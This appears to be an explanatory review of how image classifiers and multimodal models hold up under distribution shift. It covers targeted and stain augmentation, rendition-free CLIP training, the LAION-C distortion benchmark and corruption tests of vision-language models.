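In each case, the strongest competing method was a generic augmentation, which targeted augmentation beat by 3.2, 15.2 and 6.0 points. The first two results were records on an established benchmark, while Gao and colleagues assembled the bird dataset themselves. On iWildCam, generic augmentations improved results at known and new cameras along the usual trend. Targeted augmentation also gave effective robustness, meaning better results at new cameras than that trend predicts.

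The tumour result comes from a single new hospital, but there is broader evidence that varying stain colours works. In *Quantifying the effects of data augmentation and stain color normalization*, Tellez, Litjens and colleagues (2019) trained networks for four tasks on slides from one Dutch medical centre, then tested them on nine sets of slides with clearly different colours. Networks trained with changes only to shape, brightness and contrast had an average AUC of 71.6 (calculated from the paper's results), where 50 is guessing. Adding mild stain variation raised the average to 94.9.

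### What the linear-regression analysis proves

Gao and colleagues also analysed a simplified problem in which the label is a number and the model is a linear regression. It has unlimited examples from each training site but a limited number of sites, $D$. They calculated the expected excess error, meaning the error at new sites beyond that of the best possible linear model. With no augmentation, and fewer sites than site-dependent features, this is at least

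$$C\left(1 - \frac{D}{p_{\text{dom}}}\right), \qquad C = \frac{\tau^2\gamma^2\|\beta_{\text{robust}}\|^2}{1+\gamma^2},$$

where $p_{\text{dom}}$ is the number of site-dependent features, $\tau^2$ is how much they vary between sites, $\gamma^2$ is that variation divided by the variation within a site, and $\beta_{\text{robust}}$ contains the true weights of the useful ones. Generic augmentation has the same lower bound. Domain-invariant augmentation has an excess error of exactly $C$ however many sites there are, because it destroys the useful features too. With targeted augmentation, the excess error shrinks roughly in proportion to $(\log D)/D$ once there are enough sites.

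Suppose there are 505 site-dependent features, of which five are useful, with $\gamma^2 = 10$ and 250 training sites. By these theorems, the excess error is at least $0.50C$ without augmentation and at most about $0.03C$ with targeted augmentation. Training without augmentation involves estimating 505 weights from 250 sites, which leaves many undetermined. Targeted augmentation makes 500 features useless during training, so only five of these weights remain to be estimated.

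The proof assumes that the designer has correctly identified the misleading features and can randomise them without changing anything else. It also assumes that new sites come from the same population as the training sites. The guarantee for targeted augmentation requires about 30 training sites even if only one site-dependent feature is useful, so it does not apply to the datasets with three training hospitals and nine training microphones. For those two datasets, the evidence comes from the experiments.

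### When the designer misjudges the features

Gao and colleagues tested the effect of treating habitat as irrelevant by pasting animals onto backgrounds from any camera and bird calls onto recordings from any region. The figures are macro F1 scores.

| Augmentation | Known sites | New sites |
|---|---|---|
| Animals, any background | 47.1 | 34.7 |
| Animals, cameras that saw the species | 50.2 | 36.5 |
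| Birds, any region | 76.0 | 33.7 |
| Birds, same region | 75.6 | 37.8 |

Ignoring habitat lowered scores at new sites by 1.8 points for animals and 4.1 for birds, although both versions that ignored it still beat the best generic augmentation. On known microphones, the bird version that ignored habitat scored slightly higher than the one that accounted for it, so a designer who tested only there would not have noticed the mistake.

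Current wildlife software often discards most of the background. *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty* (2026) describes an increasingly common approach in which one model finds the animal and a second classifies only the cropped picture. According to *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026), cropping improves species accuracy over using the whole image. This seems to conflict with the case for keeping the habitat in the image, but a crop also shows the animal in more detail, which may outweigh the loss of background clues.

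Discarding a useful feature sometimes reduces performance only slightly. Tellez and colleagues converted slides to greyscale, which removes differences in stain colour along with any information the colour contains. They called the results mediocre and concluded that colour was useful. But when they added brightness and contrast changes, the average AUC was 93.9, only a point below the best method.

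A designer can also choose the right feature but vary it by the wrong amount. *Physics-Grounded Adversarial Stain Augmentation with Calibrated Coverage Guarantees* (Hong, 2026) reports 80.4% accuracy on Camelyon17 with weak stain variation and 88.4% with strong. But results varied by about seven points between runs, and Tellez and colleagues had found weak variation slightly better. The choice of feature mattered more in Hong's tests. A method that searches for the most harmful changes to general properties such as hue, contrast and sharpness reached 56.4%, below the 63.9% without augmentation. Hong's method, which limits the search to realistic stain changes, reached 93.9%.

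### When fine texture carries the label

Blur and noise, common augmentations for everyday photographs, can remove the information in a scientific image. A laser shining on a rough surface produces speckle, a grainy pattern of bright and dark spots that depends on the surface's fine structure. A laser cutter can use this pattern to recognise a material before cutting it. In *Structural Preservation Governs Data Augmentation in Deep Learning-Based Laser Speckle Material Classification*, Salem and Diab (2026) trained 120 networks to tell 30 materials apart, using 20 combinations of augmentations.

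Every network trained with blur had an average macro F1 below 11 out of 100. A blurred bus is still recognisably a bus, but blurring speckle removes the grain that identifies the material, so nothing in the picture supports its label any more. Independent noise on each pixel also did serious harm, and macro F1 was about 23 or lower for EfficientNet-B0, one of the two network designs. Noise that changes neighbouring pixels together preserves more of the pattern, and a regression over all the combinations linked it to better scores.

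Salem and Diab interpret this last result as improved robustness, but their test images came from the same physical samples as the training images. The experiment therefore shows which edits preserve the information needed to identify a material, but it doesn't test robustness to a new laser or new samples. Plain random cropping was also among the best options for EfficientNet-B0, so the correlated noise may have been mostly harmless rather than especially helpful.

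### Known and unforeseen shifts

ImageNet-C's rule forbids imitating its corruptions in training because they stand in for unforeseen distortions. A tumour detector has to handle a known shift, the difference in stain colour at other hospitals, so imitating that shift in training is legitimate. The detector still has to be tested at new sites. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) notes that when images come from fixed cameras, testing on the training cameras substantially overstates accuracy at new locations, because each camera keeps photographing the same background.

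Designers know some shifts in more detail than others. Gao and colleagues knew what kind of change to expect but had no pictures from the test sites. In *Connect Later*, Qu and Xie (2024) considered cases where unlabelled target data are available. One of their tasks was to classify astronomical objects, such as exploding stars, by how the objects' brightness changes over time. Experts can label only nearby, bright objects, while most of those a telescope records are faint and distant.

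Qu and Xie therefore simulated how each labelled object would look from farther away. They drew a new redshift, the stretching of light that increases with distance, from a range chosen to match the target, then adjusted the object's timing, colours and brightness. This raised accuracy on the target from 61.3% to 67.5%, or to 79.9% when they first pretrained the model on unlabelled data. Without pretraining, the simulation lowered accuracy on nearby objects by almost three points, a reasonable trade-off if the distant ones are the priority.

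Unlabelled target data can also replace some of the designer's expertise. *D-GAP* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mixes spatial frequencies from target pictures into training pictures, most strongly at the frequencies to which the network is most sensitive. Its reported scores of 36.8 on animals, 96.4% on tumours and 40.7 on birds are higher than Gao and colleagues', but the comparison is not equal because the method had access to unlabelled examples from the target sites.

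None of these results demonstrates robustness to unforeseen shifts. Tellez and colleagues state that stain augmentation works only if the augmented colours include those of the test slides. Hong estimated a suitable range from 1,000 training images and claims that each stain property of a new hospital will fall within it with at least 95% confidence. But the statistical argument covers only new images from the same population as those 1,000, and a new hospital with an unusual dye or scanner may fall outside that population.

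Slides from different hospitals differ in more than colour. *Beyond Diagnostic Performance* (2025) found that adjusting slides to a standard colour improved classification in only some tests on outside data. Stain augmentation has the same limit, since it changes only colour.

Large pathology models have reduced the need for stain augmentation. Wölflein, Ferber and colleagues (2023) found in *Benchmarking Pathology Feature Extractors for Whole Slide Image Classification* that augmentation and colour standardisation made little difference when they classified whole slides with networks pretrained on pathology images. In *Connect Later*, pretraining alone reached 91.4% accuracy on tissue slides from the new hospitals, about the same as stain augmentation alone (90.5%), and the two together reached 94.9%. On wildlife photos, pretraining barely helped, but pasting animals onto new backgrounds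 raised macro F1 by almost six points.

The features these models produce still depend on the hospital, though. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the features of ten such models reflect tissue type relative to medical centre. Additional training raised the average score from 0.72 to 0.87, where higher is better. In one model, features from five centres left out of this training had grouped by centre before it and grouped by tissue type afterwards.

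Simulated stains can also help a hospital decide whether a model suits its slides. In *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*, Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026) tested 306 models that detect a genetic feature of bowel cancer. They recoloured the same slides to imitate weak and strong staining, and dyes that were closer together or further apart in colour. Each model's AUC varied by between 0.7 and 7.9 points across these conditions and the original reference. The models with the highest AUC were only slightly more likely to be the most stable, so a hospital would need to check both AUC and stability.

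## What training on web-scale data did to the tests

The rule against training on ImageNet-C's corruptions only works if researchers know what is in their training data. They largely know this for ImageNet, because its makers told annotators to keep to photographs. But many newer models are trained on hundreds of millions of pictures scraped from the web, including blurry snapshots, heavily compressed files, cartoons and photographs of toys. Such a model may do well on ImageNet-C or ImageNet-R simply because it was trained on similar pictures.

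### An early sign from Instagram

Hendrycks and colleagues had already found a hint of this in the paper that introduced ImageNet-R. They tested a ResNeXt-101 that was pretrained to predict hashtags on about a billion Instagram images and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. The table compares it with the same architecture trained in other ways.

| ResNeXt-101 training | Error on ordinary photographs | Error on renditions | mCE on ImageNet-C | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
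|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.2% | 57.5% | 66.7 | 10.2% |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 6.1% | 47.9% | 44.5 | 11.5% |
| Instagram pretraining | 4.1% | 24.2% | 51.7 | 45.4% |

Instagram pretraining lowered the error on renditions by 33.3 points (the paper's text says 37.5%), more than three times as much as the two augmentations together. Hendrycks and colleagues noted that artistic renditions are common on Instagram, so without examining the training images they could not tell whether ImageNet-R was still a distribution shift for this network.

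On ImageNet-C the order was reversed. The Instagram network did better than the augmented one only on fog and brightness, and was 13 to 17 points worse on the three noise corruptions. On JPEG compression the two were almost equal (51 against 50). One possible reason is that Instagram pictures are often compressed or badly lit but rarely have heavy artificial grain.

Familiarity with renditions can't explain all the gains of the network trained on Instagram images, because its accuracy also rose by 35 points on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs. Augmentation had almost no effect on ImageNet-A accuracy.

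### Training CLIP without renditions

Taori and colleagues had not established why larger and more diverse training sets helped on several natural shifts. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues tested one possible explanation in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. They used CLIP, which classifies a picture by choosing the class name that fits it best.

Some of the same researchers had earlier removed training pictures that closely resembled individual test pictures, and CLIP still did well. However, at least 11 million renditions remained in that training set. A model that has seen thousands of cartoon dogs does not need to have seen the particular cartoon dog in the test. This time, they tried to remove renditions altogether:

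1. **Label.** They started from LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web pictures, which shrank to about 200 million after the removal of near-duplicates. They labelled 19,000 of these by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. A picture with fine surface texture counted as natural, and one with flat or simplified texture counted as a rendition.
2. **Sort.** They trained classifiers on 13,000 of the labelled pictures. They set the threshold so high that 98% of the validation pictures placed in a group really belonged there.
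3. **Select.** The classifiers picked out 57 million natural pictures and 16 million renditions. The researchers set aside the rest, nearly two thirds of the collection, as ambiguous.
4. **Clean the tests.** They put the test sets through the same classifiers, which cut ImageNet-R from 30,000 pictures to 15,847.

By this strict standard, at least 7.9% of the LAION pictures were renditions, compared with 0.4% of those in ImageNet's training set. Mayilvahanan and colleagues then trained CLIP models from scratch on different mixtures of 57 million pictures. The figures are average accuracies on the cleaned tests, of which five use natural pictures and seven use renditions.

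| Training pictures | Natural pictures | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million renditions, the rest natural | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million renditions, the rest natural | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random LAION pictures | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Models trained without renditions were less than half as accurate on renditions. All four training sets were the same size, so a lack of data cannot explain the drop. The researchers did not check whether the natural and rendition pictures showed the same kinds of objects. But accuracy on natural pictures stayed about the same, so missing kinds of objects probably did not cause much of the drop either.

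The result also held for training sets of 4 million to 57 million pictures. Across that range, the model trained only on natural pictures was about 0.4 times as accurate as its counterpart on most rendition tests. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore expect the same for larger datasets. This is a reasonable guess, but some current models train on billions of pictures, far beyond the range they tested.

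CLIP did learn something about renditions from natural pictures. An accuracy of 17.8% is well above guessing among hundreds of classes, and models trained on more natural pictures needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. Training on cartoons is also fine if the aim is to recognise cartoons, but the model's score on ImageNet-R is then weak evidence of how it will handle a kind of picture it has never seen.

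### LAION-C: distortions that are rare on the web

Removing every blurred, noisy or compressed picture from a web collection would probably be even harder than removing renditions. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, changed the test instead. ImageNet-C-bar's corruptions had to look different from those in ImageNet-C, but LAION-C's distortions have to look different from almost anything on the web. There are six, each at five strengths:

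- **Mosaic** divides the picture into a grid and replaces each tile with another photograph of a similar average colour.
- **Glitched** shifts blocks of the picture sideways and moves the colour channels out of line.
- **Vertical lines** redraws the picture as short, bent strokes.
- **Geometric shapes** covers it with 150 to 1,000 circles, squares and stars.
- **Stickers** covers it with 100 to 1,200 small patches cut from other photographs.
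- **Luminance checkerboard** makes alternate squares of a grid much lighter or darker.

LAION-C uses 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and chair, so random guessing would give 6.25% accuracy. Li and colleagues give three kinds of evidence that its distortions are unfamiliar to web-trained models. When they searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms, they easily found similar pictures. Models' scores on a 16-category version of ImageNet-C had levelled off, while their scores on LAION-C were lower and varied widely. The Fréchet Inception Distance was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, compared with about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C.

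This evidence is not conclusive. The search shows that ImageNet-C's corruptions are familiar, but it did not cover LAION-C's, so it can't show that those are unfamiliar. A low score can also mean that a distortion has destroyed the information in the picture, whether or not the model has seen that distortion before. The glitch effect was inspired by a public program for making such pictures, so some examples are presumably online. Still, all three results support the same conclusion, and few web pictures are likely to look like LAION-C's stronger distortions.

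### People and models on LAION-C

Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models and 19 students. Each student saw 600 pictures, each for 2.5 seconds, and then had two seconds to click on a category. High scores earned a small bonus. The best model was a version of EVA, a large network pretrained on about 30 million pictures.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model overall |
|---|---|---|---|
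| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 48.8% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 70.8% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 53.6% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 97.2% |
| Average | 47.0% | 55.2% | 67.5% |

The best people beat the best model on the first three distortions, though a second EVA model nearly matched them on glitched pictures (78.2%) and beat them on vertical lines (58.2%). The best model was far ahead on the other three. Each student apparently saw only two of the six distortions, so the 55.2% combines the best scores of several people. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models from 2024, scored 54.1% and 50.2% on a sample of the pictures. A ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe classified 81.2% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly but scored only 19.9% on the distorted pictures.

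This is a large change from 2018, when Geirhos and colleagues found people far ahead of networks on unfamiliar distortions. But the models do not seem to succeed in the way people do. At the highest strength, stickers cover about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that models use what remains of the background. They also measured whether people and models fail on the same pictures, using error consistency:

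$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of pictures that both get right or both get wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If a person and a model are each right 60% of the time, chance alone makes them agree on $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of pictures. If they actually agree on 71.2%, $\kappa$ is 0.4. The models' values ranged from about 0.15 to 0.45, much like those of older and less accurate models.

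### Why fine-tuning gives a ceiling

To check that the distorted pictures could be recognised, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large CLIP model on 336,000 ImageNet training pictures with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers, and reached about 90% or more on the other four. Accuracy on clean pictures hardly changed, at 99.2%.

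The ImageNet-C rule forbids fine-tuning on the exact test distortions, and Li and colleagues do not present the result as robustness. The model had learned to handle six particular distortions, probably using clues that people would not use, and the experiment does not show how well it would handle a seventh. It shows that the distorted pictures still contain enough information to classify most of them. Li and colleagues therefore treat the new scores as an upper limit that a model without such training should not be expected to reach.

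The limit is approximate, because more careful fine-tuning might raise it. One model not trained on the distortions scored 98.6% on the luminance checkerboard, above the fine-tuned model's 97.8%.

LAION-C will stay useful only if developers keep its distortions out of training, as Li and colleagues ask. Other researchers have already adopted the benchmark. *Back to Source* (2026), for example, uses it to test a method for adapting models after deployment.

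ImageNet-C still has some value as a test. Among 40 models that scored at least 60% on it, rankings on the two benchmarks had a rank correlation of 0.66. Web-trained models can also still score poorly on ImageNet-C. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 25.7% for a CLIP model with no training on ImageNet's labels. The model scored 55.0% on altered brightness but only 13.0% on Gaussian noise, so some noisy pictures in the training data evidently do not guarantee robustness to noise. *SwordBench* also found noise to be the main weakness. Of the 19 corruptions it tested, only Gaussian and shot noise consistently lowered accuracy across different networks.

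### Multimodal models on corrupted pictures

Multimodal models take pictures and text as input and answer questions about them. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open-weight multimodal models on 49 kinds of alteration, most at three strengths. The main results are averages over nine of the models.

On MMBench, a set of questions that mostly require looking at the picture, 64% to 90% of the mild corruptions lowered a model's accuracy by one point or less. Even strong darkening lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points on average. But mild frosted-glass blur reduced it by 8.1 points, turning the picture upside down reduced it by 10.3, and a strong resampling distortion reduced it by up to 34 for some models. Elastic distortion, another of ImageNet-C's corruptions, was also among the most harmful. Some of the loss from flipped pictures may be unavoidable, since mirroring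 a picture changes the answer to a question about left and right.

Accuracy alone can make a multimodal model look robust when it is mostly answering from the text. Saxena and colleagues therefore also asked the questions without any picture, and divided the loss from each corruption by the benefit of having the picture:

$$\text{relative corruption error} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{clean}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{clean}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{no picture}}}.$$

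If a model scores 88% with clean pictures, 65% with corrupted ones and 42% with none, the corruption has removed half the benefit of having the pictures. On MMBench, pictures added 46.7 points on average, and strong resampling removed about two thirds of that gain. On MMMU-Pro, a harder test of reasoning, pictures added only 11.9 points. One small model scored slightly higher there with corrupted pictures than with clean ones, which shows how little it was using them.

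Saxena and colleagues suggest that these models are sensitive to spatial distortions because their vision networks process a picture in small square patches, which warping and resampling disrupt. They did not test this explanation, and patches alone do not explain why mild frosted-glass blur did more harm than strong frosted-glass blur.

Results for newer models depend on the task and the corruption. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) tested 14 models that handle text, pictures and sound. Visual noise lowered accuracy by an average of 11.6 points for the six proprietary models and 11.3 for the eight open ones. But Gemini 3.1 Pro scored slightly higher under five of the seven visual alterations than on clean input, and Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus lost only 3.3 points to noise.

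*Seeing vs. Counting* (November 2026) tested Gemini 3.8 Flash on transcribing diagrams. The model got 167 of 170 clean diagrams exactly right, 165 with mild blur and 167 with stronger blur. On a second run with the clean diagrams, it got all 170 right, so blur made no more difference than repeating the test. However, diagrams have sharp lines and few distracting details, and blur in photographs could be harder for a model to handle.

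### Does designed augmentation still help?

Researchers now often treat pretraining itself as a source of robustness. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) summarises earlier findings that a model pretrained on a large dataset and then fine-tuned can be substantially more robust than one trained from scratch. It's less clear how much augmentation adds to a pretrained model's robustness, and the recent gains are mostly small.

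*InstructMixup* reports that AugMix raised the accuracy of a fine-tuned CLIP ResNet-50 by 0.7 points on bird species and 1.4 on car types. With DINOv2, a model that learns from images without captions, the gain was only about 0.2 points on each. These results are for undistorted images, so AugMix could still have helped more on corrupted ones.

*Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) tests an augmentation method on corrupted images. The method decides what to alter in a picture based on the regions a classifier relies on. With CLIP fine-tuned on 100 ImageNet classes, it raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 72.8% to 76.7%. Accuracy on clean pictures rose almost as much, from 89.5% to 92.7%, so little of the improvement was specific to noise. The loss caused by noise shrank only from 16.7 points to 16.0.

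Training multimodal models to handle degraded pictures has had mixed results. *CLEAR* (2026) trains Bagel, a model that can both generate and interpret pictures, to use its generative ability on degraded input. The model's average score on heavily degraded pictures rose from 59.6 to about 65.0, and its score on clean ones rose from 66.9 to about 70.0. The gap narrowed from 7.3 points to 5.0, a clearer gain in robustness than in the CLIP experiment, but the method involves much more than altering training pictures.

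By contrast, *Beyond Feature Fidelity* (2026) found that repairing a multimodal model's features helped little. Averaged over five corruptions at three strengths (calculated from the published results), accuracy was 58.9% with or without the repair. Adapting the model raised accuracy to 59.6% alone and 59.7% with the repair.

The spatial weaknesses reported in *VLM-RobustBench* give augmentation a more obvious role. Saxena and colleagues recommend adding heavy resampling, elastic distortion, flips and blur to pretraining images, although they did not train a model this way. Developers who follow that advice will deliberately train on several of ImageNet-C's corruptions. Their models may become more useful, but testing their robustness to unseen corruptions will require different distortions.
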